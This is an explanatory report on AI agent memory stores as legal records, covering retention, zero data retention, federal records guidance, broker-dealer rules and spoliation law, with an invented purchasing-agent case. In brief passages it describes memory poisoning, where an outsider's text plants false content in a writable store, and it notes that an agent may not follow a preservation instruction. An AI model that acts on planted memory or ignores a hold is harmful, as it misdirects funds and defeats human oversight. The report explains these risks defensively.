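# AI Agent Memory as Legal Record, Evidence and Audit Trail

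## What does an agent store about its past, and who holds it?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps, for instance by sending email, placing orders or editing files. Its core is a language model, which by itself retains nothing from one request to the next. Other software saves whatever the agent seems to remember and includes it in a later request to the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a hosted service for agents called Claude Managed Agents. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each session on that service starts without what the agent built up in the last one, unless a developer has attached a store that persists between sessions.

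Developers added memory stores so that an agent would not have to relearn a customer's preferences or repeat last week's mistake. But a note that outlasts the session is also a document that a company may have a legal duty to keep, an opponent in a lawsuit may demand, and a person named in it may want deleted. Which of those claims can succeed depends first on which notes exist and whose servers they are on.

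*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such systems, defines an always-on agent as one whose behaviour now depends on state it accumulated earlier, beyond the current prompt. An agent that runs once a day can meet this definition, but one that runs continuously and erases its state between requests does not.

### The purchasing agent: an invented example

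The following case is an invention. A company with offices in New York and Madrid uses an agent to handle its purchasing.

- **Day 1.** The agent reads an email and saves a note about a supplier's bank details. The details are false. The note names an employee of the supplier in Madrid.
- **Day 20.** The agent relies on the note and pays $48,000 to the wrong account.
- **Day 25.** Staff find the note and want to delete it.
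- **Day 40.** The named employee asks for erasure.
- **Day 60.** The supplier sues in New York.

Deleting a note on Day 25 looks like routine cleanup, but by Day 60 the same note may be the best evidence of why the money went to the wrong place. Between those dates, someone has asked to have it deleted.

### Forms of stored state

The most familiar form of agent memory is a list of saved facts that the user can open and edit. OpenAI's ChatGPT keeps a list of "saved memories", some added at the user's request and others automatically. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* also describes memory that the system derives from past chats and revises over time. The user sees only a summary of this second kind, and OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that the product does not display individually. Some of the memory that shapes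 an answer is therefore hidden from a user who reads the summary.

Chat history is the transcript itself. Software makes summaries, extracted facts and embeddings from transcripts and documents. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a passage, which lets a search find text of similar meaning even when the words differ. All of these are derived entries, which are made from earlier entries and can survive after those are deleted. In Internet and Technology Law's *Stateful AI*, lawyers at the firm Pillsbury treat them as a separate memory layer with its own retention path, and point out that a vendor can delete the raw logs on schedule while the layer built from them stays.

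Agents that do longer tasks often keep memory files. On Anthropic's service, a memory store holds up to 2,000 text documents of up to 100 kilobytes each and appears to the agent as an ordinary folder.

Ding and colleagues also include records that few people would call memories: lists of open tasks, permissions, login credentials and the conditions under which an agent should act unprompted. A revoked access token or a half-complete purchase affects the agent's next action just as a remembered fact does. In the invented case, the purchasing agent's standing permission to pay invoices is such a record, and on Day 20 it matters as much as the note.

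Ding and colleagues model any stored item as a record with eight fields, ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩. These are its content (v); the authority that lets it influence an action (a); its scope across users, tools and time (c); whether anyone may revise it (m); its provenance, meaning where it came from and what it was made from (p); a link to the decisions it influenced (r); what kind of thing it is, from mere evidence to an executable commitment (k); and a timestamp (τ). They find that most memory systems represent only v explicitly. A bare note giving an account number contains only v. With p, staff on Day 25 could have seen at once that the note came from an email, and with r they could have listed every payment that relied on it.

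### One entry from writing to deletion

Suppose the company runs its purchasing agent on Anthropic's service. On Day 1 the agent creates a small text file in its memory folder, using the same tools it would use for any other file. The service then saves a fixed copy of the content, called a memory version, and attributes it to the session. The write also appears in the event stream, the running record of the session's tool calls. A call that writes a file normally includes the text, so the false bank details are now in the file, its first version and the event stream, as well as the original email. Developers can trace a memory to the agent and session that produced it, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. This provenance is limited, because someone still has to read the session to learn that the text came from an email.

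The company can then summarise the notes with Anthropic's "dreaming" session, which consolidates scattered notes into a new store and leaves the original store unmodified. The company then points its agents at the new store and archives or deletes the old one. The false details could pass into the new supplier summary, while the version history of the original note stays with the old store.

For retrieval, the service adds a short description of each attached store to the agent's standing instructions, and the agent opens the files it needs. On Day 20 it opens the supplier note. Anthropic warns developers that because stores are writable by default, an outsider's text that steers the agent in one session can plant content in a store, which later sessions read as trusted memory.

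Every change to the file, by the agent or by staff, creates a new version. There is no restore command, so to return to an older version, someone fetches it and writes its content into the file again.

Deleting the file on Day 25 stops the agent from reading it, but its versions remain because they belong to the store, not the file. Staff can redact an old version, which removes the text but keeps the record of who changed what and when. To redact the current version of a live memory, they must first replace or delete the memory. Deleting the whole store removes everything in it, including the versions. Session transcripts are handled separately and persist until the customer deletes them, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

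Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days and may then delete them, though it always keeps the most recent ones. The invented company's Day 1 version may therefore be gone before the employee writes on Day 40, or it may still exist when the supplier sues on Day 60. Either could happen without anyone choosing it. Whether the company still has a copy depends on how often anyone edited the note and whether staff exported the history.

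Other products follow the same basic pattern but differ in the details. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and deleting the memory does not delete the chat. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, saved memories also remain after the chats they came from are deleted. Microsoft says that details Copilot inferred from chats are deleted within seven days once the user has deleted every chat in which the information appeared.

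### A store the agent reads and a log about the agent

This report distinguishes an agent's working memory store from its activity log. The working memory store holds the notes, summaries and facts that the agent reads back and that influence its later actions. The activity log records what the agent was told, read and did. People keep it for inspection, and the agent does not use it.

A false entry in the working memory store cost the invented company $48,000. The same sentence in an activity log would have cost nothing, because no payment depends on the log. A store works better when someone merges duplicates and deletes stale facts, but a log is useful only if it keeps stale and mistaken entries, because an investigator wants to know what the agent read on Day 20, right or wrong. The store alone doesn't show what the agent read. It contains a note on Day 25, but evidence that the agent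 opened the note before it paid has to come from the event stream.

In its developer guide, OpenAI makes a related distinction between abuse monitoring logs and application state. It generates the logs to enforce its usage policies and keeps them for up to 30 days by default. It keeps application state so that a feature can work.

In real products, though, records and working memory overlap. A chat transcript starts out as a record of a conversation, but it also becomes working memory once ChatGPT draws on it to shape new answers. Conversely, Anthropic's memory versions are a log of changes to a memory store. Ding and colleagues also see a conflict within append-only logs. Because software can add to these logs but not edit them, past entries are protected from tampering, but genuine deletion requests are hard to honour.

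A product may store memories without keeping a log of them. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026) explains that audit logs record that a Copilot interaction took place, when, and with which user, but omit the text. The prompts and replies are stored in the user's mailbox. Microsoft says memory actions create no audit log entries at all. As of May 2026, the company's retention policies and legal holds (instructions to stop deleting material that may matter in a legal case) did not cover Copilot memories either. Microsoft's *RM569612* (2026), a roadmap item from August, listed retention and version history for those memories as in development, with release planned for September.

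### Who holds what

When a consumer uses ChatGPT, the model provider, OpenAI, holds the memories. Model providers also hold the data in many hosted components that companies rent. For example, customers can create agents, conversations, files and vector stores (databases of embeddings) through OpenAI's developer interface, and OpenAI keeps them until the customers delete them.

The employer holds Copilot's memories. Microsoft stores each one as a contact card in a hidden folder in the user's work mailbox, so an administrator who searches for them will also get the user's ordinary contacts. Administrators can search, export and delete these memories but cannot restrict what kind of information goes into them.

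A company can also hold the whole memory store itself. Anthropic offers a "memory tool", separate from its hosted memory stores, with which the customer's own software reads and writes the files. The customer then chooses where to store the files and how long to keep them.

Outside vendors complicate the question of who holds an agent's memory. *Stateful AI* describes a business that negotiates for processing only in EU regions. Months later, the model provider enables a memory feature that stores data in the United States. Users notice nothing, but there is now a second data location that the contract never addressed. Internet and Technology Law cautions buyers that if a vendor's standard terms don't mention memory, it is probably because the terms are out of date. Cloud platforms are another possible holder. When a company uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, its data processor, the party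 that handles data on its behalf, is Amazon, not Anthropic.

Even when software runs on a user's own machine, its records may not stay there. Anthropic's Compliance API gives organizations access to transcripts of local sessions from apps such as Claude Code. These transcripts remain available for six years unless the organization has set its own finite retention period. The API does not capture local sessions under zero data retention.

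| Form | Holder | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved memories | OpenAI | Until the user deletes them; logs of deleted ones up to 30 days more |
| Agents, conversations, files and vector stores on OpenAI's developer platform | OpenAI | Until the customer deletes them |
| Claude Managed Agents transcripts | Anthropic | Until the customer deletes them |
| Versions of hosted Claude memory files | Anthropic | 30 days, and longer for the most recent |
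| Files written with Claude's memory tool | The customer | As the customer decides |
| Copilot saved memories | The employer's Microsoft mailbox system | Until the user or an administrator deletes them |

### What zero data retention covers

When business customers hear that a provider keeps none of their data, the claim usually rests on zero data retention, an arrangement in which a model provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the arrangement in roughly those words, and Anthropic says it does not store prompts and outputs "at rest" after returning the response. Both companies require customers to request the arrangement.

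The largest exception to zero data retention is memory. The arrangement does not cover features that must store data to work, which include OpenAI's hosted agents, conversations, files and vector stores, and everything in Claude Managed Agents. These features remain available when zero data retention is on. Anthropic says that requests to use them are not blocked, and that a customer who uses one has chosen to step outside the arrangement for that data. An engineer could do this without the legal department knowing.

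Providers still keep some data in every case. Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag a session, and it keeps whatever the law requires. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review and reporting.

Access to the strongest models can now depend on letting the provider retain data. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for what it calls covered models, a group that includes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse shows up only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. In August OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, in which automated checks look for patterns across related requests and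 OpenAI's staff receive only a limited signal. Both companies leave room for exceptions, so their policies differ less than the headline of Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) suggests. Anthropic now tells some organizations that they may use Fable with zero data retention, and it is introducing a program called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for customers who have difficulty with Anthropic retaining their data. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers, after written notice.

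The "zero" in zero data retention refers only to what the provider keeps. A customer that combines it with Private Safety Processing must set up storage under its own control, where the content stays for the checks to run on. Anthropic's memory tool is likewise eligible for zero data retention because Anthropic never stores the files. *Stateful AI* places zero data retention and persistent memory at opposite ends of a spectrum, which fits memory that the provider hosts but not memory that the customer hosts. If the purchasing agent used the memory tool, the provider could truthfully say that it had no copy of the false note, even though the note would be on the company's own disks.

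### What researchers have studied

Academic work on these systems is lopsided. Ding and colleagues collected 435 works, most of them from 2023 to 2026, and coded each by the stages of an entry's life it covers, so one work can count under several stages.

| Stage | Works, of 435 |
|---|---|
| Retrieving entries | 269 |
| Writing entries | 200 |
| Auditing how the agent used them | 88 |
| Forgetting | 66 |
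| Rolling back | 27 |

About 62 percent of the works touch on retrieval and about 6 percent touch on rollback. None reports how often recovery from a bad entry succeeds or what resources it requires.

Ding and colleagues call the collection a scoped map, not a census, so the percentages don't measure shares of the whole field. The direction of the skew is better supported. Most of their search rounds looked for work on governance, deletion and rollback, which should have inflated those counts, but the counts stayed low. A second coder labelled 236 of the works blind, and agreement on the stages was 0.82. The gap is narrowing. The share of each year's works that touch forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12 to 46 percent over the period, though the 2026 figure is based on an incomplete year.

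Ding and colleagues accept that this may not be neglect where agent state is short-lived, as most of it may be, because overwriting a wrong preference takes less work than building machinery to reverse it. Their complaint concerns state that is both retained and consequential, as the supplier note plainly is. They also separate three things that the count of 27 combines: restoring a stored fact, unwinding a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world. Anthropic's version history provides the first. The company needs the third, because putting the old bank details back into the file does not recover $48,000 from a stranger's account. Ding and colleagues judge the third to be the rarest.

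## When must agent memory be kept as an official or business record?

Anthropic's 30-day period for old memory versions is a product setting, and the law may require a company to keep them much longer. If a memory note belongs to a class of records that the company must keep for years, letting a version lapse before then breaks the retention rule. Whether a record belongs to such a class depends mostly on what the company used it for, and much less on whether it is a ledger, an email or a text file that software wrote for its own later use.

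The Federal Records Act leaves US government agencies a good deal of judgment about what counts as a record. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) specifies in detail which types of records firms that trade securities must keep, for how long, and how they must store them. Neither the Act nor the rule mentions agent memory.

### The test for a federal record

The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) sets out the government's current position in *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), a memo it sent to agencies on August 21. The memo covers only the Federal Records Act and sets no policy on privacy, security or the production of documents in lawsuits.

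According to NARA, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Information in any format must meet two conditions to be a record under the Federal Records Act. An agency must have made or received it under federal law or in connection with public business. It must also be "preserved or appropriate for preservation" as evidence of the agency's activities or for the value of the data in it.

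The second part of the definition mostly determines what counts as a record. An agency preserves information when it files or stores it systematically. NARA gives the example of an agency that requires its freedom-of-information staff to keep the prompts they used to search for records, in case they later have to describe the search in a sworn declaration. The phrase "appropriate for preservation" extends the definition to material that the agency ought to keep for legal or business reasons, even if none of its policies cover it.

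To decide a particular case, officials look at the circumstances. NARA lists six:

- whether the agency used the information in official business
- whether it relied on the information in making a decision
- whether staff circulated it
- whether the agency integrated it into its systems
- whether the agency controlled it
- whether the agency must keep it to meet some other business or legal obligation

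The memo assigns no weights to these and does not specify how many are enough.

Much of what people type into a chatbot stays on the provider's servers. According to NARA, information that a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude has "passively retained" does not necessarily count as received by an agency. It counts if staff download it or otherwise capture it in an agency system, and use it for official purposes.

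NARA's treatment of audit trails shows most clearly how a log's use determines whether it is a record. NARA uses "audit trail" to mean a log of queries and results, which is a kind of activity log. In one of its two scenarios, an employee researching a white paper switches the log on in case she wants to look back at her early questions. Her assignment then changes, and she never uses the answers or shows them to anyone, so the log is probably not a record. If an employee keeps such a log only to refresh her own memory, it is likely a personal file, which she can delete without anyone's approval. In the other scenario, an agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform. Storing the log does not make it a record. But when the security department suspects an employee of misusing resources and captures that person's log for an investigation, the captured log becomes a record, even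 though its content has not changed.

An agency may destroy a federal record only under a retention schedule that NARA has approved. The schedule sets how long to keep a class of records and when to dispose of it. Staff may dispose of two kinds of records early. They may destroy a transitory record, which the agency needs for less than 180 days and not for any financial or legal obligation, as soon as they have finished with it. They may destroy an intermediary record, which is used to create a later record, once the later record exists. Otherwise, the retention period depends on the type of finished document, so an email or final report that AI drafted is kept for as long as any other email or final report.

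### The critics, and what NARA can answer

A month after the memo, Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) objected in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, published on Just Security, that agencies that do not create records of their AI interactions in effect shield their decisions from oversight. Marcum (2026) read the guidance in a social media post as covering employees' prompts only if the agency maintains them on its own systems. He added that the public seemed to have had no chance to comment on the policy.

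The objection is persuasive because NARA's test is partly circular. Material on a provider's servers becomes a record when the agency captures and uses it, and the agency decides whether to capture it. An official could use a long chatbot exchange to work through a policy choice, then copy only the last paragraph into a memo. The exchange might never become a record, even though the memo would be one.

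This difficulty comes from Congress rather than NARA, though. The Act limits records to information that is preserved or appropriate for preservation, and a rule that treated every query as a record would ignore that limit. The Act also requires agencies to make records that adequately document their decisions, so an agency that captures nothing may be breaking the law. An agency without a policy on AI material is not exempt, since material may be appropriate for preservation without one. Other archives also don't tell agencies to keep everything. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* advises agencies to take a risk-based approach to which outputs, prompts and sources they retain.

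The remaining criticism is that NARA gives each agency the principal responsibility for determining whether its own AI material is a record. The memo is a defensible reading of the statute, but outsiders have little way of knowing what an agency chose not to capture.

State law can be firmer. North Carolina's retention requirements apply to both AI-generated records and records of the prompts, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*. Officials there generally may not destroy a public record unless a retention schedule allows it.

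### The Colorado Springs mayor's chatbot logs

Retention matters to outsiders because they can't obtain a log that no longer exists. Colorado Springs refused a local television station's request for the mayor's chatbot interactions, citing the Colorado Open Records Act's exemptions for work product assembled for elected officials and for deliberative material. The media lawyer Steve Zansberg describes the case in the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026).

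Zansberg expects courts to handle such requests in the same two steps they have used for emails and chat rooms. A court first asks whether the material is a public record. If it is, the government has to show that an exemption applies. The city's two reasons belong to the second step. As of September 2026, no court had published a decision on chatbot conversations under the federal Freedom of Information Act or a state public records law.

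Some governments have released their chatbot logs. The Texas Department of Transportation released many of its employees' conversations with ChatGPT. Reporters used releases from two cities in Washington State to establish that ChatGPT had written half of a letter in which the mayor of Bellingham sought funds for a Native American tribe. But the federal housing department refused a request for the prompts behind its policies, citing the deliberative process privilege. In a summary of the same article in Reason's *Are the Government's Conversations with AI Accessible Under Public Records Laws* (2026), Zansberg names poor retention, cost and claims of privilege as practical barriers that will shape future disputes. A requester can challenge a privilege claim in court, but even a successful challenge cannot recover a log that the software deleted after 30 days.

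Dille (2026) reported in November, in *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*, that two senior House Democrats have pressed for records of President Trump's own use of AI.

### A note that no person reads

All of these disputes concern conversations between a person and a chatbot. NARA's memo addresses five common uses of AI: answering research questions, summarising documents, drafting documents, revising documents, and transcribing or summarising meetings. In each, a person likewise asks for something and can read the result. The memo does not cover an agent that writes a note to itself and acts on it weeks later, although NARA says it may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

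Suppose a federal agency, rather than the invented company, had run the purchasing agent, and no employee had ever opened the supplier note. Would the note be a federal record?

Most of the six circumstances suggest that the note is a record. The agency used it in official business and relied on it, through software, to decide where $48,000 went. The note was part of a working system, and the agency could edit or delete it. The agency may also need it to account for the money. The only circumstance missing is circulation, which NARA does not require. It treats saved prompts as likely records if staff either circulated them or used them for official purposes beyond personal convenience. A note written by AI can also qualify, because NARA lists AI outputs as likely records when an agency saves them in its system and uses them for official business.

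An agency can't avoid this result by calling the note a rough note or a reminder, which NARA treats as a personal file. That category covers only material that serves a person's own purpose, and an agent's note serves the agency. It also excludes anything the agency relied on in making a decision.

The agency would have a better argument if the note sat in a store that Anthropic hosts, because it could then say that it had never captured the note in an agency system. "Passively retained" is a poor description of a file that the agent opened and acted on, but NARA's wording calls for capture as well as use. The argument would fail if the agency ran Anthropic's memory tool and kept the files on its own disks. Two identical notes that caused identical payments could therefore differ in status because of where they were stored, which is awkward for a test that is supposed to depend on use. NARA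 could fix this by stating that a hosted store under an agency's control counts as an agency system.

Even if the note is a record, the agency might try to dispose of it early. It could not easily call the note transitory, because it needs the note to explain a payment. It might instead call the note intermediary, arguing that the note was used to create the payment record, and delete it on Day 20. This argument is weak because a payment record gives the account number but not the agent's reason for choosing it. The agency would also have to check the full schedule before relying on the intermediary category, because the memo describes it in a single sentence.

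NARA's tests are also hard to apply to agent notes in practice, because they rely on somebody looking at each item and judging how the agency used it, and nobody reviews the notes. The agency would need to sort them by a rule set in advance, such as keeping every note that the agent opened before making a payment. Such a rule depends on the link between notes and decisions, which Ding and colleagues found that most memory systems do not make explicit.

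### The broker-dealer rules

Firms that buy and sell securities for customers or on their own account, known as broker-dealers, have far less discretion. Rule 17a-4, which appears in the eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, sets minimum periods by type of record. These are the ones closest to what an agent might store:

| Type of record | Minimum period |
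|---|---|
| Basic books of account | 6 years |
| Communications received and sent, including internal memoranda, that relate to the firm's business | 3 years |
| Bills payable that relate to the firm's business | 3 years |
| Evidence that someone has discretionary authority over an account | 3 years |
| Terms on which a customer opened and maintains an account | 6 years after the account closes |
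| Compliance and supervisory manuals | 3 years after the firm stops using them |

The firm must keep records of the first four types in an easily accessible place for the first two years. If a firm gave an agent standing permission to trade in a customer's account, the stored permission might count as evidence of discretionary authority, though the rule does not mention software.

The rule does not specify which AI material belongs in the table. *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026), by the law firm Duane Morris, notes that firms have not historically had to keep their employees' internet searches but do have to keep internal communications. A prompt resembles both, and as of July 2026 regulators had not decided which precedent applies. Duane Morris reports that legal advisers are telling firms to classify logs of prompts and outputs as business records without waiting for a formal rule.

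The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, has encouraged logging without requiring it. *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, suggests that firms monitor prompts and outputs, which "may include storing prompt and output logs" and tracking which model version the firm used and when. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post on agents, FINRA said that it was creating no new requirements and that its existing rules, which it intends to be technology neutral, still apply.

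FINRA's report for 2027, published on December 7, 2026, warns more bluntly that "limited auditability" may compound the risks of agents that work with little or no human checking. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms have now told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA suggests practices such as keeping detailed activity logs and keeping agents away from trading, payment and account-modification systems. A firm that followed this advice would not have let the purchasing agent pay anyone. A firm that ignored these suggestions would break a rule only if the missing material was a record under Rule 17a-4 or some other binding provision.

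### Two ways to store a record that keeps changing

Under Rule 17a-4, a firm that keeps its records electronically can either preserve them exclusively in a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, or use ordinary storage with a complete, time-stamped audit trail. "Audit trail" here means a history of changes to a record, which is narrower than its meaning in NARA's memo. The trail must show every modification and deletion, when each took place and, where applicable, which individual made it. It must also contain enough information to recreate the original record.

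Neither method suits the usual design of a memory store, in which the agent improves the store by overwriting it. For example, a note might list Lee as a client's preferred contact on March 3, and the agent might replace Lee with Ortiz on March 10.

With unalterable storage, the firm has to save one copy of the March 3 text and another of the March 10 text. The file the agent edits cannot be the official record, so the firm keeps both a working copy and a growing archive. The firm must also run an audit system that accounts for how records and changes entered the archive, and keep the audit results for as long as the records.

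With the audit-trail method, the agent can overwrite "Lee" with "Ortiz", but the trail must preserve the time of the change and enough information to restore "Lee". A log line reading only "contact updated, March 10" would not meet this requirement. The rule is harder to satisfy when the agent consolidates its memory. If it merges ten notes into one summary and deletes the originals, the firm must still be able to recreate all ten, which it cannot do from the summary.

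Anthropic's memory versions closely resemble such a trail, but their 30-day retention is far short of the required three years, and if a firm redacted a version, it could not recreate the original. A broker-dealer would have to export each version to a longer-lived system before it expires.

Whichever method it chooses, the firm needs a backup or similar redundancy, automatic checks that storage is complete and accurate, and the ability to produce any record immediately in a form people can read. An embedding alone would not meet the last requirement. If an outside company keeps the records, the firm is still responsible for them, and the outside company must generally file a written undertaking with the SEC, acknowledging that the records belong to the firm and committing to give examiners access.

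The audit trail covers actions that create, modify or delete a record, but the rule does not list reading. A firm could therefore comply in full and still be unable to show that its agent opened a particular note before acting.

### The Day 1 note under the strict rule

If the invented company were a broker-dealer, the email with the false bank details would be easy to classify. It would be a communication received in the course of business, which the firm must keep for three years. Deleting records on the ground that paying a supplier has nothing to do with the firm's securities business would be risky, because the rule expressly covers bills payable relating to the firm's business.

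The note is harder to classify. One session of the agent wrote it and another read it, which makes it somewhat like an internal memorandum. But the rule refers to communications that the firm sends and receives, and a file that software writes for its own later use may be closer to an employee's scratch pad. FINRA and the SEC have not settled the point. The cautious course is to keep the note, because it helps explain a $48,000 payment by showing that the agent adopted the false details it received by email. The email and the bank record together do not show this.

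If the note is a record, the firm must keep its text for three years from Day 1. Even under this strict rule, staff could remove the note from the agent's working memory on Day 25 so that the agent stops reading the false bank details. With the audit-trail method, they could delete the file from the working memory store as long as the trail kept the text and the time of deletion. With unalterable storage, they could delete the working copy because the archive would already hold another. They could not redact the only remaining version, or leave it on Anthropic's service and let the 30 days run out.

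The invented company is an ordinary buyer of goods, so neither NARA's memo nor Rule 17a-4 binds it. Leaving aside any logging duties under EU law, whether its staff may delete the note on Day 25 depends largely on whether they should already expect the supplier to sue, because that expectation can trigger a legal hold.

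## What must be preserved once a lawsuit is expected?

A US company that can reasonably foresee a lawsuit must preserve the information relevant to it, including information it was previously free to delete. Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. A party responsible for it may have to pay legal fees, be barred from using some of its own evidence, or lose the case.

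The duty to preserve information for an expected lawsuit comes from court decisions. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs only what a federal court may do once a party has lost electronic information. The rule creates no duty to preserve and leaves the common-law duty in place, according to Grimm's (2015) summary for the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and training body.

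### When the duty begins

e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* reproduces the rule together with the drafting committee's notes, which judges use to interpret it. The committee wanted courts to consider how much reason a party had to expect a lawsuit and to see that the information would matter in it. It also warned judges against hindsight, because the first signs of a dispute often reveal little about the lawsuit that follows.

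The duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit is separate from any retention schedule. A broker-dealer could breach Rule 17a-4 by letting a note expire too soon, even if it breached no duty in any particular lawsuit. A company with no retention schedule can still commit spoliation.

The duty to preserve can begin before anyone announces a hold. *From Signal to ChatGPT* (Stuhlmiller and Guarnera, 2026) describes a 2026 Delaware Court of Chancery ruling on lost messages in a suit over the merger of World Wrestling Entertainment (WWE). WWE's lawyers had told its controlling stockholder, Vince McMahon, and others to preserve their messages and suspend automatic deletion. According to the Delaware Courts opinion, they instead shortened the deletion periods on Signal, a messaging app, in some chats to hours or less. The court held that their duty to preserve messages about the sale began before the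 company issued its hold for the sale. It also held that circulating a notice was not enough, and that each person had to switch off automatic deletion.

From 2006 to 2015, the federal rule barred most sanctions under the civil rules when a party lost information through the "routine, good-faith operation" of a computer system. The committee observed in its 2006 notes that such systems overwrite information, often without the operator's awareness, as many agent memory stores do. Since 2015, routine operation has been only one factor in deciding whether a party took reasonable steps to preserve information, and a party may have to interrupt it when a lawsuit is expected.

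### Rule 37(e) step by step

A court may act under Rule 37(e) only if three things are true.

1. **The party should have preserved the information.** The rule does not apply to anything lost before the duty arose.
2. **The party lost it by failing to take reasonable steps.** The committee did not expect perfection. A court considers the party's resources and its experience of litigation, and a party may choose a cheaper method if it is "substantially as effective". The failure of a cloud service may excuse a loss, though the court may ask whether the party knew of the risk and guarded against it.
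3. **Nobody can restore or replace it through additional discovery.** Discovery is the stage of US litigation in which each side must hand over relevant material. If another copy turns up, the court should take no further measures.

What the court may do next depends on whether it finds prejudice or intent.

| Further finding | What the court may do |
|---|---|
| The loss prejudiced another party | Order measures no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice, such as excluding a specific item of evidence or letting the parties tell the jury about the loss |
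| The party intended to deprive another party of the information's use in the lawsuit | Presume that the information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case, or enter a default judgment |

Negligence, even gross negligence, does not meet the intent requirement. The committee reasoned that information lost through negligence might have helped either side, so presuming that it was unfavorable to the party that lost it could distort the trial. Once a court finds intent, it does not need to find prejudice separately. It also need not impose any of the severe measures, and should not if the lost information was relatively unimportant.

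*PharmacyChecker.com v. National Association of Boards of Pharmacy* (2025), summarised in Sidley's *Notable Cases and Events in eDiscovery* (2026), shows how the milder branch works when a vendor holds the data. PharmacyChecker claimed that the defendants' conduct had reduced its traffic from search engines. In March 2022 it learned that Google would close the analytics service that held its traffic data and that the data would be inaccessible after July 1, 2024. Without a lawyer's help, an employee downloaded what he thought was relevant, but he missed 19 months of figures broken down by search engine.

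The judge applied a negligence standard to decide whether PharmacyChecker had taken reasonable steps, and found that it had not. She refused to bar all its evidence about Google and Bing traffic for those months, because more than eight years of detailed figures survived. PharmacyChecker had to present its numbers for the gap as estimates and pay the legal costs of the spoliation motion, and the defendants could tell the jury about the loss. Anthropic's 30-day limit on old memory versions creates a similar problem, because the customer knows the expiry date and can export the data before then.

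State courts may apply different standards from federal courts. In the WWE case, the Delaware court found recklessness and presumed certain facts against the defendants, who could rebut them only with clear and convincing evidence. A federal court applying Rule 37(e) would have needed to find intent before presuming that the lost messages were unfavourable.

### Rulings on deleted AI chats

No published ruling appears to address the loss of memory that an agent wrote for its own later use. The closest decisions involve people who deleted their chatbot conversations.

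In *Miller v. Regions Bank* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2026), a lawyer had filed a brief containing four invented quotations. On April 20, the judge ordered him to produce his ChatGPT history by April 29. He cancelled the account on April 23. He would still have had access until April 30, but he requested a $5.27 refund for the remaining week, which ended his access immediately. The judge found bad faith and inferred that the missing history would have shown ChatGPT generating the quotations. eDiscovery Today's *Career-Altering Sanctions Imposed on Counsel for Deleting ChatGPT Account* (2026) lists penalties including a public reprimand, removal from the case and a six-month suspension from practice.

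The case is less useful as a guide to Rule 37(e) than its facts suggest. The judge doubted that the rule applied, because the lawyer had deprived the court, not another party, of the information. The judge relied instead on the court's inherent power to punish bad faith, and added that the lawyer's conduct would satisfy the rule's intent requirement.

*Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, a Delaware case, offers even less guidance on this point. Krafton's chief executive admitted at trial that he had deleted AI chat logs, but Cooley's *Yes, Your CEO's AI Prompts May Be Discoverable (and Can Be Problematic)* finds no new legal standard in the opinion. Together the cases show that judges will treat AI conversations like any other evidence, but they don't establish how much of a changing memory store a company has to keep.

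### Why agent memory is hard to hold

The usual legal hold is an email telling named employees not to delete things. In K&L Gates' *Preserving AI-Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026), the law firm warns that this may fail for AI data, because the tool stores the data and the vendor's or employer's settings may go on deleting it whatever employees do. Some tools overwrite information as people use them, and some keep it only in audit logs that somebody must first switch on. (ESI means electronically stored information.)

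An agent can also alter the evidence on its own. The purchasing agent could correct the supplier note on its next run, or a consolidation session could merge the note into a summary while staff are still reading the hold email. Adding "do not delete supplier notes" to the agent's standing instructions is a weak safeguard, because a model may not follow the instruction. Removing the agent's permission to write to the store is more reliable.

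How vendors store data can also limit what a legal hold preserves. An employer that placed a hold on a worker's mailbox in May 2026, for example, could not assume that the hold protected the Copilot memories stored there. Under zero data retention, the provider has no stored prompts or outputs to preserve.

Even a perfect copy of the store would not fully explain the payment, because the agent's actions on Day 20 also depended on its model, its standing instructions, its permissions and the files it opened. The company cannot copy Anthropic's model, but it can record its exact version and save the instructions and settings.

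#### Is a snapshot enough?

A snapshot copies the whole store at one moment. If the agent had reworded the supplier note on Day 22, a snapshot taken on Day 25 would contain the new wording, but the supplier's lawyers would want the wording that the agent read on Day 20. The company should therefore save the existing version history and session records for events before the hold, as well as the current files.

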